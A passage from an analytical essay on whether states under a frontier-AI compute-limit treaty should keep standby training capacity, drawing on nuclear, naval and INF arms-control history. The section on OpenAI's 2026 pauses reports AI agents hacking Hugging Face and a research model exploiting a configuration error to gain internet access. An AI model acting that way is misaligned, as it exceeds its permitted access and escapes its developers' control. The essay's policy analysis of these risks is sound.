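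Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the naval limits at the end of 1936. The *Takasaki* entered service as the carrier *Zuiho* in December 1940, after about a year of conversion. The *Tsurugizaki* followed about a year later, and the *Taigei* late in 1942. A large carrier that Japan laid down in 1937 took more than three and a half years to build, so converting the tenders saved time. But Japan converted them only after the treaties had expired, so they look more like preparation for a lawful exit than like cheating. That would have done little to reassure a country that expected to fight Japan soon after the exit.

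The American *North Carolina* class was also a hedge hidden in a ship's structure, because its design let builders fit larger guns. But in this case the 1936 treaty stated when the United States could use the larger guns, so the other parties knew what would trigger the change.

### An American missile after 16 days

The INF Treaty banned the production and flight-testing of ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, but it allowed research that stopped short of either. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile, later identified as the 9M729. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced it would begin research on a conventional ground-launched missile of its own. It said the work would comply with the treaty and would stop if Russia returned to compliance.

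The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the banned range. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, cited the 16-day gap as proof that Washington had long been preparing to leave. President Putin made the same argument and ordered his government to prepare a symmetrical response.

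The United States replied that its research had been public and lawful, and that Russia's violation had caused it. The 16 days between the treaty's end and the test are also misleading. The United States had suspended its obligations on 2 February, and in March the Pentagon said that it had started making components, which the treaty would have prevented before the suspension. Officials told reporters that month that they hoped to flight-test a cruise missile in August. The engineers therefore had 197 days from the suspension, which is a plausible time to prepare a missile that the navy already used.

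Russia was therefore right that the United States had prepared, but this did not show that the United States had cheated. The timing is consistent with research that stayed within the treaty until February 2019, but does not prove it, because Russian officials had no way to look inside the programme. The treaty's inspections were temporary and had ended in 2001, as Vaynman and Volpe note. The Americans had the same problem with the 9M729. Russia displayed the missile in January 2019 and gave its range as 480 kilometres, but no one can measure a missile's range by looking at it.

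The test also strengthened an older Russian complaint, because it used a Mk 41 launcher, a type the United States had installed at a missile defence site in Romania. Russia had argued for years that those launchers could fire Tomahawks and so violated the treaty. The Pentagon answered that the system it tested was different from the one in Romania. Even if that was true, Russian planners would reasonably have wondered how long it would take to convert one into the other.

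### Why Safeguard C was easier to read

| Case | Public declaration | Stated trigger | Legality | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard C | Yes | Soviet abrogation, or tests judged essential to security | Lawful | Sites, exercises and any resumed test |
| Soviet standby plants | No | Wartime mobilisation, kept secret | Forbidden | Buildings, but not their purpose or output |
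| Japanese tenders | Ships yes, purpose no | None | Arguably lawful | Hulls, but not the plans for conversion |
| US missile research | Yes | An alleged violation already under way | Lawful by the American account | Announcements and flight tests, but not laboratory work |

The United States publicly told the Senate about Safeguard C, and the treaty allowed it. This didn't prove American intentions, since a state can announce a hedge and still plan to break the treaty first. Announcing the hedge does make later deception harder, because a government that has named a trigger must explain itself if it acts without one. But Safeguard C also covered tests that Washington judged essential for other reasons, so a suspicious Soviet official could reasonably have read it as permission to leave the treaty whenever that suited the United States.

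The INF case suggests that declaring a hedge, tying it to a trigger and having a good legal case may not convince the rival. Russia denied the violation that had set off the American research, so it could not accept that the research was a response to one. Announcing the research was probably more useful with America's allies. NATO governments had accepted the charge against Russia by the end of 2018, and they would have found a secret missile programme much harder to defend.

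Safeguard C's greatest advantage was that the Soviet Union would probably detect an atmospheric explosion of any size, so it did not have to work out what American crews intended. Converting a tender was also fairly visible, and it kept the ship in a dockyard for about a year. A plant like Stepnogorsk, however, could begin filling bombs without looking any different from outside. When the last step is hidden or very quick, a rival has to judge the preparations themselves, and the same equipment becomes much more alarming.

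Even with Safeguard C, the Soviet Union could see only part of the capacity. The detailed plans were classified, and nobody outside the American government could confirm that the response time was two months rather than two weeks. This didn't matter much, because a surprise test series would have given the United States some useful data, whereas a surprise use of Stepnogorsk's product could have killed enormous numbers of people.

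### What openness costs

If a rival's main worry is what it can't see, a hedging state could simply show it more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this is difficult. They model a deal between a state that might secretly arm and a state that monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the first state will comply only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

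Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which a cheater would lose, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with its position after being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

A hedge raises λ, because finished plants and practised crews would let a cheater succeed sooner. Suppose, purely for illustration, that S is 4, G is 20 and k is 1. If λ is 0.1, monitoring has to catch a cheater at least 17 per cent of the time. If a hedge doubles λ to 0.2, the required chance of detection rises to 69 per cent. A state that improves its readiness can therefore make previously adequate monitoring inadequate, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

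More openness would help a rival tell a hedge from preparation to cheat, but it may also reveal things that would help the rival win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that without this risk, some level of monitoring could always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With the risk, a deal is possible only if a state can open up enough to reassure its rival and still be safe.

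Besides finding targets for bombers, inspectors may discover that a hedge is weak. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty considered the low stocks acceptable only while other countries did not know about them. British ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it if it learned of the shortage. Soviet inspectors touring the American Pacific sites after 1969 would have found rocket launchers in storage and other agencies using the buildings. That would have reassured them about American intentions but weakened any deterrent effect.

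Iraq suffered far more for its secrecy. It had ended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept people who could restart them and planned to do so once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, since the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

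Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that full inspections would have avoided the 2003 war. Their claim seems too confident, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. But the case shows that an honest reason for secrecy can look the same as a guilty one. American suspicion was understandable, since Iraq had concealed most of its earlier biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

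States can sometimes reduce the security risk of inspections by showing less. In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. American negotiators proposed a sensor at one missile plant to show whether a departing missile was a banned type without exposing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the arrangement good enough. An outside inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying could also help, as long as neither side's spies got into it.

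A hedging state could show its rival how soon it can resume restricted activity by letting inspectors see only the necessary item that takes longest to prepare, not every crew and workshop. If a test series needed special rockets that took six months to assemble, inspectors could count the parts in storage without examining the rest of the programme. This works only if the state has no hidden rockets and no faster way to test.

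Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states could verify limits on military AI in this way. They expect its uses to be hard to distinguish without access to the systems' inner workings, and that access would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that states agree on how they behave rather than on what they possess, and accept that other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

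## What standby frontier AI capacity would consist of

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a limit on training may be easier to verify than the limits on military AI that Vaynman and Volpe doubt. No limit on training is in force. If states agreed on one, each would have to decide what capacity to keep on standby in case another broke it.

Standby frontier AI capacity would consist of the equipment, staff and know-how that a state keeps so that it can resume training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Standby capacity is hot if it is running on permitted work, warm if it is idle but maintained, and cold if the state would have to rebuild it from plans. The American capacity for atmospheric nuclear tests was warm in the mid-1960s and close to cold by the late 1970s. Much of the capacity to train AI would probably be hot, because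 the same chips can do permitted work.

### The limits in one draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks.

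The draft limits compute, or computing power, which it counts in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training uses these operations to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The draft has four rules:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
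- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden, though the coalition can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Developers may not give a model from before the agreement more than 10²³ operations of further training.

The ceiling is low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026).

Owners would also have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. The H100 is a common NVIDIA AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Big data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

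The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips.

Both countries would therefore keep their data centres, their existing models and the engineers who run them. They could still practise medium-sized training runs, with approval, but would lose practice in large ones. The United States would start with an advantage, because its models are about seven months ahead of China's by the estimate Finke uses. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

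Yet the draft gives neither side a lawful way to use this capacity if the other cheats. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues rely instead on sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against the violator. A state that suspended the agreement because of a breach might try to keep its chips, but the other parties could then treat it as a second violator.

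### Chips already in use

The chips used to train a model can also run the finished model for users, which is known as inference. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the connections between the chips are fast enough, the owner of an inference site with that many chips could stop serving customers and begin a forbidden training run within days, or perhaps hours.

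The run would pass the limit almost at once. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours, 10²⁶ in about 12 days and 10²⁷ in nearly four months. Real runs would probably take longer, since Scher and colleagues call half speed optimistic, and the developer must also test the result. The response time ends when training starts, so it could be much shorter than the wait for a useful model.

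Customers pay for AI services every day, which keeps the data centres' chips powered, their faults repaired and their operators in practice. An empty nuclear test site earned nothing, and the United States had to organise flights to observe eclipses to keep its crews busy. A government would want these data centres even if it were certain that nobody would ever cheat, so they are latent capability that also works as a hot hedge, as Iran's enrichment plants did in 2019.

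AI chips lose value fairly quickly, however. Scher and colleagues put their working life at only a few years, so a state that kept the same chips for a decade would have little capacity left. Their draft allows factories to replace old chips but lets the United States and China jointly limit production to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips for a breakout. The ban on better chips would slow the loss of value, because old chips are less of a handicap if the rival has nothing newer.

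Warm chips should wear more slowly because the state keeps them switched off. But operators would still have to keep the cooling and power equipment working, and they would discover some faults only when they turned everything on.

### Controls that slow a restart

An agreement could make chips much less ready for training while still letting them serve customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users, but not for a large training run, which has to pass corrections to the weights between groups constantly.

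A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 such groups. To train a frontier model efficiently, the site's owner would first have to reconnect them in front of the inspectors. Nobody has published an estimate of how long that would take. If it took weeks, the limit would work like the minimum response time that a treaty on rearmament could set, and it would give the other side some warning.

Other controls could remove the hedge completely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that themselves enforce a limit on computation, or need a licence to operate. If a country's own regulator issued the licences, the government could lift the restriction in a day, but if a rival or an international body issued them, the country could not resume without permission, however many chips it owned. Scher and colleagues mention switches that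 would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave these switches out of the draft.

Most of these controls do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of the methods they studied to need years of development. A near-term agreement would have to rely more on inspectors, cameras and simple cable changes that a determined owner could reverse.

### Buildings and power

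A state that had dismantled its data centres would have to build new ones. Finke cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, showing that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre takes 12 months and the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility took about four months. That facility may have been smaller, so four months is an optimistic figure for a state starting from nothing.

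Both figures also depend on the chips being available. If states had destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They left this step out of their draft because it would also end the useful services that existing chips provide.

Buildings and electrical equipment keep their value longer than chips do. A bigger risk for a warm site is losing its power supply to other users. A government would find it hard to reserve a gigawatt for years while factories and households were asking for it.

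A cold hedge also gives rivals plenty of warning. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to find sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, electrical substations and waste heat. Construction on that scale would be even harder to hide if rivals were watching for it.

### Saved weights, data and software

Model weights are the easiest component to store. They are files, so a state can copy them, keep them offline and load them again within hours if it has suitable chips. They also save a lot of work, because a developer can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch.

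Saved model files do not wear out, but their value depends on what everyone else has. If all development stopped, the best model from before the agreement would still be the best ten years later. If research continued under a compute cap, small new models might overtake it. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they can hardly prove that no one has kept another copy of a file, so each side should assume the other has saved its best models.

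Training data is also cheap to store. It gradually goes out of date, which matters more for recent events than for mathematics or grammar. Developers also train models on practice tasks, such as repairing a program, which may stop working when the software they depend on changes.

Training software has the same problem, because engineers write it for particular chips, networks and supporting programs. Stored software can also become unsafe without changing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a common program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February 2026, but did not release a new version at the time. A training system archived before the correction would still contain the flaw when restarted years later. A hot system would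 receive such repairs as part of normal work.

### Experienced teams

A state would need few people to restart frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and other technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They quote David Luan, who headed Amazon's research laboratory for general AI, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". The standing Joint Task Force 8 was about that size in 1965.

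People who run permitted services stay familiar with large clusters and their faults, but they get less practice in choosing how to train a new model or deciding whether to stop a large run that is going badly. The draft's medium-sized runs would preserve some of this judgement, but they wouldn't give staff experience with problems that appear only with 100,000 chips. Underground nuclear tests were similarly incomplete practice for people who might have to test in the atmosphere.

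If a team breaks up, its members will find other jobs and some will not want to come back. Nobody knows how fast their skills would fade, because AI companies have been growing and so provide little evidence. The loss of the people who made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, suggests that written instructions would not be enough after a decade or two, and AI training methods change faster than warhead production methods.

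AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might reduce this loss by reading the old code and running experiments to help a new team relearn what its predecessors knew. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents for 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June (OpenAI 2026). But a company that works this way depends on its best models, so switching them off would also weaken its ability to do research.

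The table lists these ingredients. Only the construction times and the decade for rebuilding chip supply come from published estimates. The rest are rough judgements, because nobody has put a frontier AI programme into storage and restarted it years later.

| Ingredient | Hot | Warm | Cold | Main cause of lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Months to buy, a decade or more without factories | Wear and newer chips |
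| Buildings and power | Ready | Days to weeks | About 4 to 12 months | Loss of the power supply |
| Saved weights | Ready | Hours | A complete new training run | Better models elsewhere |
| Data | Ready | Days to weeks | Months | Age and broken practice tasks |
| Training software | Hours to days | Weeks | Months | Changes in chips and other software |
| Teams | Days | Weeks to months | A year or more | Departures and lack of practice |

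Response time depends on whichever necessary component takes longest to prepare, as it did in the Pacific. If the government needed a year to find a team, maintained chips would be of little use until then.

### A compute cap and a research ban

A compute cap alone does not stop progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that rate held for the five years of the initial agreement Finke proposes, a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end could reach a level of capability that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, because 3⁵ is 243.

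The result depends heavily on the rate, which is uncertain. Over five years, the gain would be a factor of 32 if the requirement only halved each year, but more than 3,000 if it fell by a factor of five each year. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone contributed a factor of 7.2 according to the same research, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

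Under such a cap, researchers would keep their jobs and test new ideas in small runs, so readiness could improve without anyone funding it. They could not be sure every method would work at a larger scale, but they would have many to try. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the cap regularly, because better methods soon make any fixed number outdated. Lowering the cap would limit the models people may train, but would not remove what researchers had learned about training bigger ones.

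Under a research ban, the chips would stay ready for use because they could still serve customers, but the research team would become less ready each year. The draft treaty forbids anyone to teach or publish banned research, so experienced researchers would have no obvious successors. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview former researchers and track where they work. These measures would make each country less able to resume research if the other broke the treaty, which might be acceptable if both complied.

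One side could gain an advantage by secretly continuing research on training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect, at least if they were exploring a different approach to AI. If a secret team continued to improve training methods at the average rate for two years, it could then train a given model with one-ninth of the compute. Even if the compliant side switched all its chips to training within days, it would need nine times as many chips as the secret team to match it, unless it could learn or steal the new methods.

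### What a head start is worth

The length of a head start matters more when AI is improving quickly. If some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, a head start of *H* months is worth a factor of

2^(H/T)

If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a six-month head start multiplies that length by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the honest side's best model could finish a job that takes a person one day, the violator's could finish one that takes nearly three days. The table shows how this multiple changes with the assumed doubling time.

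| Doubling time | 2-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7.6 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

Training methods alone are estimated to improve threefold a year, which means doubling every 7.6 months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

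Under a cap, though, progress would not follow a trend from years of open competition, when companies buy more chips and improve their methods at the same time. A secret violator would have fewer chips, could not recruit openly, and would have to spend effort on hiding, so its progress might be much slower than the formula implies.

An open breakout could start much faster. A state with 100,000 chips in permitted use could go from a limit of 10²⁴ operations to a run a hundred times larger in about two weeks. Developers without a cap would normally take several years to reach that scale in steps. The violator would gain a lot in its first months, then slow down because it had used up its spare chips. A hot hedge is most valuable against this kind of breakout, since the other side could make the same jump a few weeks later.

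### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's voluntary pause in 2026 provides recent evidence on restarting. In July, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward signal for success, on its latest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted that run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place.

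In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company had also stopped using its frontier models internally.

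These restarts show that a developer can stop and resume large-scale training within weeks. The technical restart alone probably took less time, because OpenAI also used the time to improve security. A government reacting to a violation could skip some of that work, at the risk of losing control of its own models.

But both pauses tested only hot capacity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer services continued during the first pause. The staff had no reason to leave, and nobody limited the connections between chips. It is unclear how far the largest run had got before the pause, because OpenAI first called the run "planned" and later said it had restarted it. An eleven-day pause is also weak evidence of whether a team could return after five years.

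### Testing Finke's four months

Finke's proposed notice period of four months, equal to the fastest construction time so far, relies on several assumptions about standby capacity. One is that the cap is high, roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, so an outside state would need a new data centre to reach it. Under the much lower cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 12 days. These chips would cost around $31 million at the 2025 price and could fit into an existing building, so construction time would be a poor guide to how much notice is needed.

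Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. If the agreement tracked chips from the factory, members might learn of a large purchase well before building began. They could then accept a longer notice period and still be free of the restrictions in time to respond.

If the outside state builds in four months and a member gives four months' notice on the first day of construction, both can start large training runs on the same day. If the member takes two months to notice the construction and one month to decide, the outside state can start three months earlier. If construction took 12 months, the member could take the same three months and still have five to spare. In both cases, the member must be ready to train when the notice period ends, which would be easy with hot capacity and very unlikely with cold capacity.

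Finke's calculation does not cover the harder case of a member that cheats. Such a state already has chips, power and buildings, so it could start training within days. At a four-month doubling time, an honest member would fall behind by a factor of two if it waited out a four-month notice period and by a factor of eight if it waited 12 months, so it would have a strong reason to suspend the agreement at once. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, which would leave suspension for breach as the main lawful way to resume.

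## Whether states should keep standby AI capacity

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would still have their AI chips, the main thing they would need for a readiness hedge, whether or not they wanted one. They would have to decide whether to keep that capacity ready, slow it down or give it up.

The case for keeping it ready has five premises:

1. Another party, or a country outside the agreement, may break out.
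2. The lead it gains could be decisive.
3. Standby capacity would let other states close the gap in time.
4. Closing the gap would be better than any other response.
5. Keeping the capacity would not itself bring on a breakout.

A separate political argument is that doubtful governments may refuse to sign a treaty unless they can keep standby AI capacity as insurance. This argument can hold even if some premises of the other arguments for standby capacity fail, because a government may want insurance that it could never sensibly use.

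### Who might break out

MIRI doubts that a country outside an agreement could make much progress on AI. NVIDIA and other American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch them. If the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply an outsider, its existing chips would gradually wear out and it could not replace them with anything comparable.

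This is a good answer about outsiders, at least for some years, but it does not cover members. The United States and China would hold much of the world's AI hardware, and MIRI expects states that want to leave the treaty to pose "an outsized risk". A hedge would therefore mainly protect these two countries against each other.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first it gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has less to copy as the gap closes.

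Suppose the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but its research is so much slower that the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it restarts. In this example, the leader loses only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead, as Gan assumes it can.

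The example also makes the follower unusually weak. On its own, it does research at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan derives that figure from judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data about China. If the two countries start level, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately.

Nobody can test in advance whether a few months' lead would be decisive, so a cautious government would probably plan as if it could be. But a state that starts well ahead has less need to be able to resume restricted AI work quickly than its officials are likely to claim.

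### Whether a restart would come in time

In Gan's model, an agreement remains worthwhile only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. This condition becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although nobody's AI models have improved. Countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The leader then has less time to respond and has to monitor more intensively.

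Response time matters because it uses up part of this shrinking window. The table shows the last month in which cooperation is still worthwhile.

| Time the leader needs to restart | Monitoring at half the cost | Main example | Monitoring at double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 18.9 | Never |
| 1 month | 30.6 | 14.8 | Never |
| 2 months | 25.4 | 10.9 | Never |

In the main example, each month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months, which supports the third premise. But a leader that needs two months to restart and has cheap monitoring can sustain the agreement longer than one that can restart immediately and has expensive monitoring. Better detection can therefore help more than a faster restart, as with nuclear testing.

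The exact dates mean little because Gan had no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, and had to choose those values. The direction of the results is more useful. For instance, if computing power stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking. Limiting chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, could therefore make an agreement last longer without making either side quicker to restart.

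Even an instant restart would not close the whole gap if the violator had secretly improved its training methods.

### Whether a hedge invites a breakout

The fifth premise is doubtful because, when both sides can restart quickly, each has reason to fear being second. According to MIRI, if countries learn of a forbidden project and are not certain that anyone can stop it, those with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race. One violation could then lead every state with standby capacity to start using it.

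The main reply is that states would have the hardware anyway. Unless they destroyed their chips, which Scher and colleagues' draft does not include, they would keep some ability to resume restricted work and could choose only how quickly they could do so. But a government that stores frontier models, keeps a training team together and rehearses a restart adds to the danger in a way that a government running chatbots for its citizens does not.

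Unlike nuclear weapons in a disarmed world, moderately better AI may not let a state destroy its rival's capacity to catch up. If so, states would fear being second less than Schelling described. That fear would return if AI became good enough at cyberattacks to disable a rival's data centres, and states might not know when AI had reached that point.

### Insurance for doubtful governments

Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which governments have just shut down a dangerous AI system and understand that worse ones are coming. The best outcome would be to stop entirely, but the United States and China each worry that the other will race ahead. A government in that position might agree to limit training if it knew it could restart.

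Finke similarly argues that governments will prefer agreements they can plausibly leave, because they will probably change their minds about AI more often than about other subjects. They are also more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little freedom. But a right to leave is of little use to a state that has dismantled everything it would need afterwards, so the same reasoning favours keeping some standby capacity.

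The Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 treaty shows that staying ready to resume a restricted activity can win consent for an agreement. Keeping test ranges on standby did little to weaken that treaty, because no explosions take place at an idle range. Standby AI capacity, however, would keep in place many of the chips, models and people that the agreement is meant to restrain.

The political argument also works best on governments that are only partly convinced of the danger. Scher and colleagues expect political will to appear once leaders understand how extreme the risks are. Fully convinced leaders would have little need for a promise that they could resume restricted activity, and leaders who saw no danger would not sign. Most governments would probably fall between these positions, so the argument deserves weight. But a treaty whose members are all only partly convinced may not survive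 its first disputed violation.

### A rival's advantage or a loss of control

People who want to limit AI worry about two dangers that have opposite implications for resuming restricted work. If the danger is that a rival gains an advantage, resuming may restore the balance, much as American nuclear tests would have answered Soviet ones. But if the danger is that developers lose control of a very capable system, resuming adds a second dangerous project and gives both sides a reason to hurry.

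In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argued that superintelligence is not comparable to nuclear weapons in this respect, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else. If that is right, a state gains nothing by resuming development to match a violator.

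Gan gives a condition that can express both views. Once a country has discovered a violation, it should restart only if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

Here p₁ is the probability of catastrophe if only the violator develops AI, and p₂ is the probability if both countries do. Z is the value of controlling the outcome, χ is the share of control the country expects in an open race, and Y is the value of surviving, apart from any control. The cost of developing AI is c, and the cost of waiting is d. The left side is the control the country regains by restarting, counted only if humanity survives. The right side is the extra cost plus the extra danger.

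In the main example, p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4, χ is 0.5, Z is 4, Y is 1 and c − d is 0.6. The left side comes to 1.2 and the right side to 0.8, so the country restarts. If p₂ rises to 0.55, the left side falls to 0.9 and the right side rises to 0.95, so the country would rather wait.

But if p₂ is 0.55 and p₁ is already 0.5, the right side is only 0.65, and restarting is again the better choice. The decision can therefore depend more on how much danger the second project adds than on how dangerous AI is overall. A government has little to lose by joining in if it thinks the violator will probably destroy everyone anyway, but that is a worrying basis for deterrence.

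These probabilities are much lower than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario. When Gan uses that scenario's risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than take that risk, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible. The agreement then works until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

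If AI is much safer, so that a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the leader would restart without hesitation, but both countries gain so little from the agreement that it justifies the cost of monitoring for only about three days. Halving that cost extends this to about five months. The numbers are illustrative, but the conflict seems real. The more a state needs the agreement to prevent a loss of control, the less its rival should believe that it would resume the restricted activity.

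Supporters of standby capacity can answer that a violator would not know how its rival judged the danger, and that even a modest chance of a restart might deter it. That is fair, but it helps a reckless government more than a careful one, because the government most afraid of losing control of AI, and so most attached to the agreement, would have the least believable threat to restart.

The argument that a careful country should restart in order to finish first and contain the reckless one depends heavily on containment, which nobody has shown how to achieve. Gan's main calculations assume something similar, since the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from both projects. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if both countries pause for 24 months. If each project instead stays dangerous until it reaches that stage itself, the chance is 79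 per cent.

### What could go wrong with stored capacity

A saved frontier model would attract thieves. Under a freeze it would keep its value for years, and stealing it would give them the result of training they could not lawfully, or perhaps physically, carry out themselves. A state can keep spare copies offline, but a model that serves customers has to run on connected machines.

Better security would protect the AI model and also provide some of the benefit of standby capacity. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Unlike a faster restart, tighter security gives the leader more time to respond without making its rival more afraid of a surprise race.

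Pressure to use standby AI capacity may be harder to control than it was under Safeguard C. Safeguard C declined partly because hardly anyone had a reason to defend an idle atoll, whereas AI companies would have a lot of money at stake. Scher compares the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, worth about $10 billion at the time, with NVIDIA's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Annual sales and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the AI industry is clearly the larger interest.

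Companies could weaken the rules without breaking them. Finke warns that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse could use its last months to prepare for a larger effort, so the limits might have to cover such preparation too. Officials and contractors who had maintained standby capacity for years might also be quick to believe an ambiguous report of cheating.

If states did resume, AI could advance much faster than it would have without the pause. The last stage of development in Gan's model, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists, takes 18 months at full speed. After a 36-month pause, it takes less than four months, because computing power has doubled every six months during the pause and is 64 times as large. Developers would have safety research from the pause, but much less time to notice that something was going wrong.

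Finke would reduce this jump by raising the limit gradually. That could work at a planned end to the agreement, but in an emergency restart, a government trying to catch up with a violator would be tempted to skip the steps just when they would be most useful. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, without knowing how far away the edge is. Restarting after a long pause would mean approaching the edge several times faster.

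### Stopping the violator instead

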